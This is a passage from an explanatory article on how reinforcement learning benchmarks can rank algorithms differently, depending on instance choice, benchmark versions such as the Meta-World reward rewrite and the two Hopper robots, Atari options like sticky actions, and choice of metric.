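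They trained three common algorithms separately on each instance. PPO and TRPO learn from fresh experience and limit how much each update changes the policy, while TD3 learns from stored experience. On the Quad instance with obstacle lengths of 0 and 6, PPO and TRPO did equally well. With lengths of 0.5 and 3, PPO led TRPO by about 0.75 on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal.

Algorithms generally scored better on the simplified instances than on the others. Choosing a "typical" instance can also mislead. The typical pendulum in this experiment had the average mass and length of the other four, but an algorithm's score on it may differ from its average score over all pendulums, particularly if the algorithm succeeds up to some mass and fails above it.

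PPO got stuck on two of the five Quad instances, where it kept crashing into the same obstacle, and never reached the goal on one Pendulum instance and one Swimmer instance. Jayawardana and colleagues suggest that the reward is part of the cause. The standard pendulum reward penalises strong torque, and its designers may have set that penalty to suit the standard mass. A heavier pendulum needs more torque, so the same penalty can discourage the agent from swinging it up at all.

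### Traffic signals in Salt Lake City

The three small tasks show that the choice of instance can matter, but their instances were hand-picked. For a more realistic test, Jayawardana and colleagues ran six traffic controllers from the RESCO benchmark on intersections modelled on real ones in Salt Lake City. They described each intersection by its lanes, lane length, speed limit, traffic inflow and turning lanes, and weighted it by how often its type occurs in the area. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports 164 unique intersections, but its appendix gives the number as 345 and does not explain the difference.

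Four of the controllers learn (IDQN, IPPO and two versions of MPLight), and the other two follow fixed rules. The fixed-time controller repeats a tuned cycle of green phases, and max pressure gives green to the movements with the greatest difference between the traffic waiting to enter and the traffic ahead. The score was average delay per vehicle, with an untuned fixed-time controller as the baseline.

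The "reported" result comes from re-running the controllers at a single RESCO intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany. IPPO scored 0.84 there and looked like a good method. Across the Salt Lake City family it scored 1.7, the worst of the six controllers, and did worse than even the untuned baseline. Both rule-based controllers did significantly better than all four learning ones, although the fixed-time controller had looked weak in the original benchmark.

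This result undermines the inference from one intersection to a city, but Jayawardana and colleagues warn against reading it as evidence against learned traffic control. They designed the experiment to test a way of evaluating controllers and left aside other influences on performance, such as how much tuning and how many seeds each learning algorithm needs at each intersection. Learned controllers might do better with more of both, whereas a fixed cycle is easy to tune.

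### Do standard settings give the right ranking?

Traffic control might be unusual, so Jayawardana and colleagues repeated the comparison on three standard tasks using CARL, the configurable benchmark described earlier. They chose a few values for each parameter and ran every combination, weighting each equally. Cartpole, for instance, had four pole lengths, four cart masses, four pole masses, three push strengths and three levels of gravity, for a total of 576 instances. Besides the algorithms already mentioned, they tested SAC, which learns from stored experience and is rewarded for keeping its actions varied, and ARS, which makes random changes to a simple policy and moves it in the directions that score well.

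| Task | Instances | Result at the standard setting | Result across the family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 576 | PPO, TRPO, DQN and ARS tie with perfect scores | PPO, then TRPO, DQN, ARS |
| Pendulum | 180 | TRPO first | SAC first |
| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 120 | SAC, then TRPO, PPO, TD3 | SAC, then TRPO, TD3, PPO |

The standard cartpole is too easy to separate the algorithms. Across the family of cartpole settings, PPO fully solved 61% of instances and TRPO 56%, while all four algorithms did poorly on nearly 17%. The standard half-cheetah, by contrast, was a fairly good guide to the ranking across its family, since only third and fourth place changed. The appendix suggests that varying more half-cheetah parameters would have changed the scores more.

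Small differences like these can add up when a paper averages over several tasks. Jayawardana and colleagues took pendulum, half-cheetah and a continuous version of Mountain Car, formed every combination of one instance from each, and ranked four algorithms on each combination. SAC came first in 43% of combinations, TRPO in 26%, PPO in 19% and TD3 in 12%. SAC ranked first and TD3 last at the standard settings, and these were also their most common ranks. But a researcher free to choose one instance of each task could have ranked any of the four first without changing the list of tasks.

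### Estimating a family's score on a limited budget

Running all 576 instances means training 576 agents per algorithm, and more if runs are repeated with other seeds. Most researchers can run only a sample. Jayawardana and colleagues compared three ways of choosing one.

1. **Random sampling with replacement.** Draw instances at random according to their weights, allow repeats, and average the scores. The average is right in expectation, but it varied a lot from sample to sample.
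2. **Random sampling without replacement.** Draw in the same way but never pick an instance twice, then rescale the weights of the chosen instances so that they add up to 1. This worked well on the three control tasks, where all instances had equal weight, but gave inaccurate estimates for traffic.
3. **Clustering.** Group instances with similar parameters using *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Run the real instance nearest the centre of each group, and give it the combined weight of the whole group. This was the most consistent method, and its estimates were reasonably accurate once the sample reached half the family.

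They then changed the traffic weights to test how well the methods handled failures, defined as intersections where vehicles waited more than 20 seconds on average. Sampling without replacement erred in one direction when failures were rare and in the opposite direction when they were common. Clustering worked well in both cases if the budget covered at least half the family. They recommend clustering in general, but sampling with replacement when instances have many parameters, because *k*-means performs poorly on such instances.

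Half a family is still a lot of settings to test, at 288 cartpoles or 82 intersections for each algorithm. Simple random sampling can use fewer settings if the researcher reports the uncertainty, as with a random sample of tasks. If scores across the family have a standard deviation of τ, the average of 20 random draws has a standard error of about 0.22τ, however large the family is. Twenty is a realistic number, since *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), which tests single agents across changing physics, uses 20 sampled settings for training, 20 for testing within the training range and 20 for testing outside it.

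Running both algorithms on the same sampled instances also makes a comparison more precise, because difficulty that affects both largely cancels out of the difference between their scores. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality* (2026) draws instances from stated distributions, stores the full parameters and seeds of each, and gives every algorithm the same starting states and random disturbances. It also builds the instances so that the best possible policy is known, which lets a researcher tell a hard instance from a failing algorithm.

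A researcher could also choose instances as the results come in. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) studies procedures that decide after each score which task and which agents to sample next. When agents' rankings on individual tasks differed greatly from the overall ranking, choosing tasks by proportional representation reduced errors faster.

Clustering, unlike random sampling, assumes that instances with similar parameters give similar scores. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, make the same assumption when they prove that a finite set of environments can represent an agent's general ability. The assumption is plausible for many physical parameters, but it can fail at a threshold. In the earlier grid world, cutting the episode from 62 steps to 61 puts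 the goal of a 32-cell grid out of reach, so two nearly identical configurations can have completely different scores.

### Testing one agent on thousands of generated levels

Mazes and terrains have too many possible layouts to list, so researchers generate them with programs. Each layout is called a level. Unsupervised environment design is the study of how to choose the levels an agent trains on so that it copes with levels it hasn't seen. Papers in this field usually test the trained agent on a small set of mazes drawn by hand.

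Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, object that these mazes are arbitrary. Success on a dozen layouts that someone found interesting does not show how an agent does on mazes in general. It also doesn't test the field's main claim, which is that its methods produce agents that cope even with the worst solvable levels. They propose a different test:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels and make sure that each can be solved.
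2. Run the trained agent for ten episodes on every level.
3. Find the α% of levels on which this agent did worst.
4. Run the agent again on those levels, and report its average success in the new episodes only.

The result is the agent's conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. It is the average over all levels at α = 100, and over the agent's hundred worst levels at α = 1. Each agent is scored on its own worst levels, so researchers cannot choose levels on which a competing agent happens to do badly.

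Step 4 prevents a selection error like the one from picking six tasks out of 14. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) simulated an agent with a 50% chance of success on each of 2,000 levels and gave it four episodes per level. By chance, the agent failed all four episodes on about 6% of levels and succeeded only once on another 25%. The "worst" quarter consisted entirely of such levels, so its average success rate appeared to be 0.19. Ranking the levels on one set of episodes and scoring them on another gave the worst quarter an average of 0.49, close to the true 0.5.

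Rutherford and colleagues used the test to compare several methods with domain randomisation, which trains on random levels. Two established methods, PLR and ACCEL, keep a store of levels that seem useful for learning, and ACCEL also edits them. Their own method, SFL, selects levels that the agent solves only sometimes. It scores each level *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's probability of success, so the score is highest at *p* = 0.5.

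On Minigrid, a family of small mazes, most methods did about equally well on the hand-drawn levels, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst generated ones. In a navigation task with one robot, all methods had similar averages over the 10,000 levels, and SFL again led on the worst. With several robots, the established methods did no better than training on random levels. Tests on the hand-drawn levels had therefore missed a real difference between the methods, and some of the field's apparent progress disappeared when random training was a strong baseline.

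Rutherford and colleagues designed both SFL and the test on which it did best, so it matters whether other researchers find SFL useful. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adopted SFL's way of scoring levels on Minigrid, with ten seeds per method. The paper's own method clearly improved on earlier methods there, but only when it scored levels this way, which supports the idea behind SFL.

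SFL's advantage depends on the level generator. When Rutherford and colleagues generated Minigrid mazes with at most 30 walls instead of 60, all the methods performed very similarly, and random training was competitive again. But in robot navigation, SFL kept its lead when there were fewer obstacles.

### Fourteen training methods on five walking robots

Most methods for choosing levels have been compared on mazes and other two-dimensional tasks. In October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues tested 14 of them on five simulated four-legged robots. They used the same PPO learner throughout and five seeds for each combination of method and robot, for a total of 350 training runs. Eight parameters, including slope, stair height and gap width, defined each level. The researchers tested every robot on random levels of reduced difficulty and on structured terrains, such as regular stairs and trenches,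 that no method had trained on.

The table gives the best method and its success rate for each robot, with domain randomisation at full difficulty for comparison.

| Robot | Best on random levels | Best on unseen structured terrain | Domain randomisation (random / structured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL-grow, 91.2% | ACCEL-grow, 59.0% | 84.5% / 52.5% |
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP, 64.0% | Terrain-CL, 45.8% | 34.9% / 30.2% |
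| Go2 | Terrain-CL, 34.1% | ACCEL, 33.4% | 20.0% / 20.4% |
| Barkour | Terrain-CL, 60.1% | SFL, 45.2% | 20.9% / 22.3% |
| Spot | PAIRED+BiBC, 17.9% | PAIRED+BiBC, 23.2% | 14.9% / 9.9% |

The best method changed between the two kinds of terrain on three of the five robots. Some of these changes are firmer than others. On Go1, ACCEL-LP fell significantly behind on structured terrain. On Go2, ACCEL was statistically level with the leader on random terrain too, so noise could explain the switch. Barkour has the most striking case: SFL solved only 31.1% of the random levels, about half as many as the leader, but came first on structured terrain. (The benchmark uses a simplified version of SFL, so this is not an exact test of the original.)

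No method was among the best on every robot and set of levels. Terrain-CL, a common robotics method that moves a robot to harder ground when it succeeds, was among the best in 13 of 20 cases, and ACCEL in 11. Domain randomisation at full difficulty was never among the best, even when the test levels came from the same distribution as its training levels.

Simple controls complicate this seemingly strong evidence for carefully chosen levels. When Gilewicz and colleagues kept the levels random but made them much easier, success on Go1's random test levels rose from 34.9% to 61.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the best method. Comparing a new method only with full-difficulty random levels could therefore make a gain from an easy start look like a benefit of the method's level selection. On structured terrain, the easy random levels reached 38.6%, compared with 45.8% for Terrain-CL,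 so choosing levels does seem to help there.

Varying the training settings doesn't favour one type of learning algorithm either. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 (which plans with a learned model of the environment) on 18 control tasks. They used five ranges of physical parameters for training and two for testing, one close to the normal values and one shifted away from them. All three algorithms could benefit from varied training, but how much depended on the task, the algorithm, and the training and test ranges.

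### SMACv2 and what the randomness has to achieve

An agent can also memorise a fixed instance. In the original StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, every battle on a map begins with the same units in the same places. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters by training blind agents. Each agent received only its own identity and the number of steps that had passed, so it could learn only a fixed schedule of actions. On several maps, the blind agents won as often as agents with normal sight. On all but four maps, at least one blind agent learned a good policy.

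A high win rate on many of the old maps was therefore weak evidence that a team had learned to respond to its enemies or coordinate under uncertainty, which is what most papers used the benchmark to show. Ellis and colleagues made three changes in SMACv2:

- Each episode draws the units in a team at random, with a fixed probability for each of three unit types.
- The units start in random positions, either facing a mirror image of their own formation or surrounded by enemies.
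- Each unit type has its true sight range and attack range from the game, with a minimum attack range, where previously all types shared the same values.

Blind agents could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps. QMIX, which was also in the earlier re-analysis of StarCraft maps, generally did better than MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO. However, MAPPO was still improving on some maps when training ended, and these comparisons used only three seeds.

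Random parameters do not guarantee a meaningful test, however. In *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026) examined benchmarks that hide a parameter, such as the direction of a wind, to see whether agents benefit from working it out. They measured how much knowing the wind would improve predictions of the next step. In their grid world, the improvement was large when averaged evenly over all positions. Over the positions an agent visited, it was only about 9% as large, because the wind had already blown the agent to one side and its position showed which way the wind was blowing. An algorithm with a mechanism for inferring the wind would therefore have little to gain, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the mechanism doesn't work.

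Making the wind stronger did not reliably solve this, but moving the agent to a random position every ten steps raised the benefit about fivefold. Smirnov and colleagues used agents that act at random in three simple environments, so the figures would differ for trained agents. Ellis and colleagues used a similar safeguard that works with trained agents. They removed the information an agent is supposed to need and checked whether it still succeeded.

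### Who chooses the distribution?

A sceptic could object that the researcher can still introduce bias, by choosing the parameter ranges, the probability of each value and the weights instead of six configurations.

The objection is correct. When Jayawardana and colleagues gave the cartpole instances five different sets of random weights, without changing any score, PPO came first under one set and last under another. The ranges are also a matter of judgement. Their cartpole family includes push strengths of 1, 50 and 100, but leaves out the standard cartpole, which uses 10.

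The weights given to different instances can decide a comparison. Suppose the greedy agent from the grid world scores 0.9 on small grids and 0.1 on large ones, and the exploring agent scores 0.7 and 0.6. If large grids have weight *w*, the greedy agent's overall score is 0.9 − 0.8*w* and the exploring agent's is 0.7 − 0.1*w*, so the greedy agent wins if *w* is below 2/7, or about 29%. In general, reweighting can make either of two algorithms win unless one scores at least as high as the other on every instance.

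Researchers can also adjust a distribution after seeing scores. Gilewicz and colleagues set their terrain ranges to suit one robot, W01-TEK. At full difficulty, no method solved more than 5% of levels on three of the other robots, so they made an easier set the main one. This was sensible, but it is the kind of data-dependent decision that Gelman and Loken describe. They also published the full-difficulty results, so readers can check whether the decision changed the ranking.

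Sampling from a distribution still has advantages over picking instances. A researcher can state the distribution in a few lines, and a critic can judge whether it is reasonable without knowing any results. For some tasks the weights can come from real-world data, such as the traffic data from Salt Lake City, though engineers in New York would need different weights. Where no natural weights exist, as with gravity on cartpole, a researcher can report the break-even weight instead of defending a single choice.

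Nearly all the computation needed to measure overall performance goes into training agents to obtain the scores *sᵢ*. If a paper publishes its score on every instance, a reader who disagrees with the weights *pᵢ* can recompute the ranking in seconds without retraining any agents.

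## Can two versions of the same benchmark rank algorithms differently?

Jayawardana and colleagues changed the settings of a task on purpose. Researchers can also compare results from different versions of a task by accident, because programs with the same name may not be identical. A developer may have rewritten the reward in an update, two teams may have built the same robot separately, or two software libraries may have different defaults.

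Such differences often change the scores but don't always change the ranking. Suppose algorithm A leads B by 10 points on an old version of a benchmark, and a new version is easier. If A gains 5 points and B gains 8, A still leads by 7. B overtakes A only if it gains over 10 points more than A does. Comparing A's score on the old version with B's on the new one is much less reliable, because B comes out ahead if it gains more than 10 points, even if A would have gained just as much.

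### How Meta-World's rewards changed

Meta-World is a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as closing a door or moving an object to a goal. Its designers wrote the original rewards, now known as V1, by taking one reward for picking up and placing an object and removing the steps that other tasks didn't need. On some tasks, an agent that learned to maximise its V1 reward would still rarely succeed. After users complained, the developers rewrote many of the rewards, as Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021) explain in *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*. The new rewards, V2, overwrote V1 in the software, and the benchmark kept its name.

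On the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step when the arm succeeds, while the V2 reward ranges from 0 to 10. But papers report success rates, not rewards, so V1 and V2 results are both percentages and look comparable. Citing the benchmark's paper doesn't show which version someone used, because the 2020 conference edition reports V1 results and the 2021 revision reports V2 results.

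McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, measured how this confusion had affected comparisons of multi-task algorithms, which train one agent on many tasks at once. They re-ran three methods under both rewards, with ten seeds each. Soft Modularization (SM) combines shared network modules differently for each task. PaCo gives each task some of its own parameters in addition to a shared set. MOORE combines several shared "expert" networks and forces them to represent different things. The table gives success rates in percent on MT10 and MT50, which contain 10 and 50 tasks.

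| Method (reward behind published score) | MT10 published | MT10 re-run, V1 | MT10 re-run, V2 | MT50 published | MT50 re-run, V1 | MT50 re-run, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM (V1) | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo (V2) | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE (V2) | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

In their 2024 paper introducing MOORE, Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo compared V2 results for MOORE and PaCo with a V1 result for SM. In these published scores, MOORE ranked first on MT10 and SM last. In the re-runs, SM ranked first, MOORE second and PaCo third under both V1 and V2.

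Neither version of the benchmark therefore reproduces the published MT10 ranking, but mixing them does. If we take SM's re-run score from V1 and the other two from V2, we get 83.2 for MOORE, 73.6 for PaCo and 71.4 for SM, which is the published order. SM leads MOORE by 10 points under V1. Switching to V2 adds 21.8 points to MOORE and 13.5 to SM, which cuts SM's lead to 1.7 points. The re-runs show that most of MOORE's published lead of 16.9 points came from the difference in reward between versions, but the V2 scores are too close to a tie to show that SM is the better method.

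The results for MT50 are less clear. SM and MOORE are nearly level in the table under both rewards. However, an appendix to the same paper gives MOORE 72.0% under V2 instead of 65.3%, which would put it well ahead of SM. The appendix also lists PaCo's published MT10 score as 71.6%, not 85.4%. With that figure, PaCo and SM would nearly tie in the published results, though MOORE would still come first.

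Tuning may also have affected the re-runs, since McLean and colleagues took each method's hyperparameters from its original paper. PaCo's came from work with V2, so its drop to 26.2% under V1 may partly reflect unsuitable settings. SM's came from work with V1, yet it still ranked first on MT10 under V2.

PCGrad, a method that adjusts the updates from different tasks when they conflict, had a published success rate of 90% on MT10, but this result can no longer be checked. McLean and colleagues obtained 70.5% under V1 and suspect that the original experiment used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available. Published scores for QMIX on StarCraft maps also differ without explanation.

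### Why the size of a reward matters

All the multi-task methods in this comparison build on SAC, which learns a Q-function, *Q(s, a)*. This is an estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the algorithm compares its estimate with a target made from the reward it received and its estimate for the next state:

loss = (*Q(s, a)* − [*r* + *γQ(s′, a′)*])²

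The formula leaves out SAC's bonus for varied actions, which does not affect the point about scale.

If every reward is 120 times as large, the correct values of *Q* are also 120 times as large. An error of 10% then adds 120² = 14,400 times as much to the loss. This is a problem when one network learns several tasks. If one task gives a reward of 1,200 per step and another gives 10, the network mostly learns to reduce its errors on the first task, and can neglect the second with little effect on the total loss. The original *Meta-World* (2019) had warned that different reward scales can bias a learner toward the tasks with large rewards.

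McLean and colleagues trained a multi-task version of SAC under both rewards and found that V2 gave a much lower Q-function loss and a higher success rate. The lower loss alone is weak evidence that V2 made learning easier, because smaller rewards automatically produce smaller errors. The higher success rate is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that scale was the reason, because the V2 rewards also have a different structure. For example, V1 stored whether the gripper had already closed on an object, while V2 depends only on the current state. Running V1 with its rewards rescaled to V2's range would help separate the effects of scale and structure.

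### Meta-learning on the two versions

Not every algorithm depends on the reward in this way. McLean and colleagues also tested two meta-learning algorithms, which train on many tasks to adapt quickly to new ones. MAML learns starting parameters that a few updates can adapt to a new task. RL² uses a network that takes its own past actions and rewards as input. On ML10 and ML45, which have 10 and 45 training tasks and five unseen test tasks each, MAML's results under V1 and V2 did not differ statistically. RL² matched MAML under V2 but did much worse under V1.

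Whether MAML beats RL² or ties with it therefore depends on the version. McLean and colleagues suggest that MAML was unaffected because their implementation fits a simple linear estimate to each new batch of data instead of training a Q-function by gradient descent. The linear estimate keeps the size of the updates under control. Their RL² uses the same kind of estimate, but its network also receives the raw rewards as input, and input values in the hundreds or thousands can make a network hard to train.

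MAML's stability may not extend beyond this experiment. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning*, Wang, Bing and colleagues (2023) collected published success rates for ML1, in which an agent adapts to new goal positions within a single task. On pick-and-place, MAML scored 12% under V1 and 80% under V2, and RL² scored 24% and 98%. PEARL, which infers from experience which task it faces, scored 28% under both, making it the best of the three under V1 and the worst under V2. Wang and colleagues copied these scores from earlier papers because they couldn't reproduce them, so differences in tuning may have contributed to the change in ranking.

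Wang and colleagues wanted to compare their own method, MoSS, with VariBAD, whose published results used V1. They avoided the version problem by running MoSS under V1 as well as V2. On pick-and-place, MoSS scored 60% under V1 against VariBAD's 29%, a lead of 31 points. If they had used only their V2 result of 100%, the lead would have appeared to be 71 points. The V1 runs also showed that MoSS did worse than VariBAD on the simple reaching task, scoring 52% against 100%.

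Meta-World+ now lets researchers choose either reward, so they can reproduce older results. McLean and colleagues also ask researchers to report the version they used and to run baselines themselves instead of copying scores. A task's name is still not enough to identify its reward, because their example code uses names such as "reach-v3" although no third set of rewards exists.

### Two robots called Hopper

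Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling over. It appears in two popular collections of control tasks, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite, which both use the physics simulator MuJoCo. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, asked whether algorithms that do well on one Hopper also do well on the other. They list three important differences:

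| | OpenAI Gym | DeepMind Control |
|---|---|---|
| Body | three joints the agent controls | an extra link in the torso, and a fourth joint |
| Reward per step | bonus for staying upright, plus forward speed, minus a small cost for strong torques | always between 0 and 1 |
| After a fall | the episode ends | the episode continues to 1,000 steps, and the robot earns nothing while it is down |

The third difference affects what an agent experiences in training. In Gym, a robot that falls returns to its starting position and tries again. In DeepMind Control, an unskilled agent may spend most of an episode on the ground, where it gets no reward, so it rarely gets the rewards it needs to learn.

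Voelcker and colleagues trained SAC, MBPO and ALM on both robots, with 30 seeds each. Unlike SAC, MBPO and ALM learn a model of the environment and use it to improve the policy. In Gym, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. In DeepMind Control, SAC struggled but earned some reward, while MBPO and ALM earned none.

The ranking changes as well as the scores. Returns in the two suites are on different scales because DeepMind Control limits them to 1,000 (1,000 steps with a maximum reward of 1 each) and Gym has no such limit, so a return of 800 in one can't be meaningfully compared with 800 in the other. But the order of the algorithms within each suite doesn't depend on the scale, and a researcher could have used "the Hopper" to argue either for learned models or against them.

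Early termination seemed a likely cause, so Voelcker and colleagues also tested the Gym robot without it. MBPO performed poorly in this version, but SAC and ALM earned about the same returns as before. Termination may therefore explain part of MBPO's failure in DeepMind Control, but it can't explain ALM's. Their experiment didn't separate the effects of the extra joint and the different reward.

Tuning is another possible cause. All the algorithms came from papers that had tested them in Gym, and Voelcker and colleagues used the same hyperparameters everywhere. Moderate tuning in DeepMind Control didn't make MBPO or ALM perform well, though a more thorough search might have. TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model, does well on this robot, so the results don't show that learned models are useless on it.

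The problem extends beyond Hopper. *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) reproduced MBPO's published results on Gym tasks but found a performance gap between Gym and DeepMind Control, both for MBPO and for other algorithms that train on experience generated by a learned model. MBPO is essentially SAC with this generated experience added, so when SAC succeeds on a task and MBPO fails, the generated experience is a likely cause, even though it helped in Gym.

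The choice of Hopper can also change what an algorithm appears to do. DIAYN is designed to learn, without any task reward, a set of "skills" that a second network, the discriminator, can tell apart based on the robot's behavior. The original 2019 experiment used Gym's Hopper with early termination, and the robot learned a variety of moving skills. When Voelcker and colleagues repeated it in DeepMind Control, the robot moved into a different pose for each skill and, in almost all cases, held it for the rest of the episode. Fixed poses are easy to tell apart, so they satisfy DIAYN's objective. In Gym, falling into a pose ends the episode, which may be why the robot learned to move instead, but this is not proven because the robot's body also changed between the two experiments.

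Voelcker and colleagues agree that the different rankings might not be surprising if the two Hoppers are treated as different tasks. But they argue that few people care about a simulated hopping robot for its own sake. Researchers use it to represent a wider class of problems, and if success on one Hopper doesn't carry over to another, it is unclear which class either represents. They contrast this with ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark on which the ranking of algorithms largely held when other researchers collected new test images.

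### Atari options and defaults

Researchers run Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which connects an agent to an emulator of the original console. Most also use a library such as Gymnasium or Dopamine, which adds wrappers of its own. Castro lists the options at both levels, including these:

| Option | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Frame skip | how many frames each chosen action lasts | 4 |
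| Frame stacking | how many recent observations the agent sees together | 4 |
| Action set | all 18 joystick events, or only those with a distinct effect in the game | the smaller set |
| Sticky actions | the probability that the emulator repeats the previous action | 0.25 |
| Idle start | the maximum number of "do nothing" actions at the start of an episode | 30 |
| End on life loss | whether losing a life ends the episode | no in Gymnasium and Dopamine; yes in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3 |

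Frame skip and frame stacking determine how often the agent can act and how much it sees. With the defaults, it chooses an action every four frames, or about 15 times a second. Its input combines four observations spanning about a quarter of a second of play, which lets it detect which way a ball is moving. A single image wouldn't show this. Early work on the ALE used a frame skip of 5. Over 200 million frames, an agent makes 40 million decisions at that setting and 50 million at a frame skip of 4, so two papers can report the same amount of training even though their agents made different numbers of decisions.

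The action set changes how many choices an agent has to explore. In Phoenix, a shooting game, several joystick positions have the same effect, and the smaller set has 8 actions instead of 18. Players of Pong and Breakout originally moved the paddle continuously, but the ALE reduces this movement to a few discrete actions.

Castro's tests used only DQN, so they can't show whether these options change a ranking.

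### Sticky actions and an algorithm that memorises

Sticky actions do change a ranking, and their designers intended them to. The Atari 2600 has no source of randomness, so in the original ALE, the same sequence of actions always produced the same game. An agent could get a high score by memorising a good sequence, without looking at the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced sticky actions to prevent this. If the agent chooses action *a*, the emulator executes:

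- *a*, with probability 1 − *ς*;
- the previously executed action, with probability *ς*.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* sets *ς*, the probability that the emulator repeats the previous action instead of taking the new one, to 0.25. The emulator makes this random choice on every frame until the new action takes effect, so the average delay is a third of a frame. The chance that an action is still waiting after a full frame skip of four is 0.25⁴, or 0.4%. An agent that watches the screen can easily correct for such short delays. But if a memorised sequence depends on 20 precisely timed changes of action, the chance that all 20 happen on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

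Machado and colleagues tested this with the Brute, an algorithm that builds a tree of the action sequences it has tried and follows the best one. In an earlier study, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Machado and colleagues compared it with DQN and with Sarsa, an older learning algorithm that they combined with hand-designed image features. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames, without and with sticky actions.

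| Game | Brute (without / with) | Sarsa (without / with) | DQN (without / with) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 / 308 | 4,173 / 3,411 | 3,501 / 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 / 428 | 2,098 / 1,851 | 4,687 / 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 / 0.0 | 32.1 / 31.8 | 32.2 / 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 / 81 | 1,340 / 1,204 | 1,397 / 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 / 148 | 723 / 583 | 673 / 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute fell from first place to last on Asterix and Space Invaders, while DQN's scores changed by no more than about 11% on any game. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions separate agents that respond to the game from agents that memorise it. SMACv2 later did much the same for StarCraft. The change in ranking is justified because the two versions measure different abilities, and few researchers want a benchmark that rewards memorisation.

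Sticky actions may also affect comparisons between ordinary learners. On Space Invaders, Sarsa beat DQN by 50 points without sticky actions but trailed it by 104 with them. The 50-point lead was small compared with the variation between Sarsa's runs, so the change in ranking could be noise.

Another way to add randomness is to start each episode with a random number of idle actions, but this leaves the rest of the game predictable and has no effect in Freeway. Some researchers instead started agents at random points in games recorded from human players. This can make scores impossible to compare, because an agent that starts late in a game of Pong can no longer earn the full 21 points.

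### Losing a life, and changing several settings at once

The 2015 DQN paper treated a lost life as the end of an episode during training but tested the agent on whole games. This teaches the agent that losing a life is bad, because no reward can follow the end of an episode. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) found that the technique was essential for matching DQN's published performance, even though the original paper had barely described it. Machado and colleagues noted that it can also hurt performance, and recommended ending episodes only when the game is over. CleanRL doesn't follow this recommendation because it uses the wrappers from Stable-Baselines3.

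A subtler version lets the game continue after a lost life but records the loss in the agent's memory as the end of an episode. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) tested its algorithm on three games with and without this information, and concluded that researchers should not compare results that use it with results that don't.

In *Dopamine*, Castro, Moitra and colleagues (2018) tested how these options affect more than one algorithm. Ending episodes when the agent lost a life could change reported performance dramatically, but it affected DQN less than the newer algorithms they tested. Such unequal effects could reverse a close ranking, though they don't report a case where this option alone did so. Sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow but left Rainbow ahead.

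They did find a change in ranking when they switched several settings together. They ran four algorithms on two games, five times each, first with the settings from the algorithms' original papers and then with Dopamine's defaults. On Space Invaders, the relative performance of the algorithms hardly changed. On Seaquest, C51 led by a large margin with the published settings, and IQN was the weakest of the three newer algorithms. With Dopamine's defaults, IQN appeared to lead from early in training. (C51 and IQN both extend DQN by predicting a range of possible returns instead of a single average.)

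Unlike the published Meta-World comparison, this one didn't mix versions. C51 and IQN had the same listed settings within each set of runs, so each set was a fair comparison in that respect, but the two sets gave different winners. Five of the listed settings changed between the sets. Two of them, sticky actions and life loss, belong to the environment. The other three control how the agent learns: how quickly it reduces its random moves, how much experience it collects before learning starts, and how often it updates a second copy of its network. Finding out which of the five made IQN overtake C51 on Seaquest would require changing them one at a time.

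## How do metrics, normalisation and the number of runs change the ranking?

Two researchers can train the same algorithms on the same version of the same tasks and still publish different rankings. To reduce hundreds of returns to a few numbers, each has to choose how to scale the returns so that tasks are comparable, how to average them, how many runs to use, and when in training to measure.

### Eight tasks, one outlier and two winners

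Suppose algorithms A and B get the following scores on eight tasks, where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1.

| Task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| B | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Five common metrics disagree about which algorithm is better:

| Metric | Calculation | A | B | Winner |
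|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | add the scores and divide by eight | 1.75 | 0.85 | A |
| Median | halfway between the fourth and fifth scores in order of size | 0.75 | 0.85 | B |
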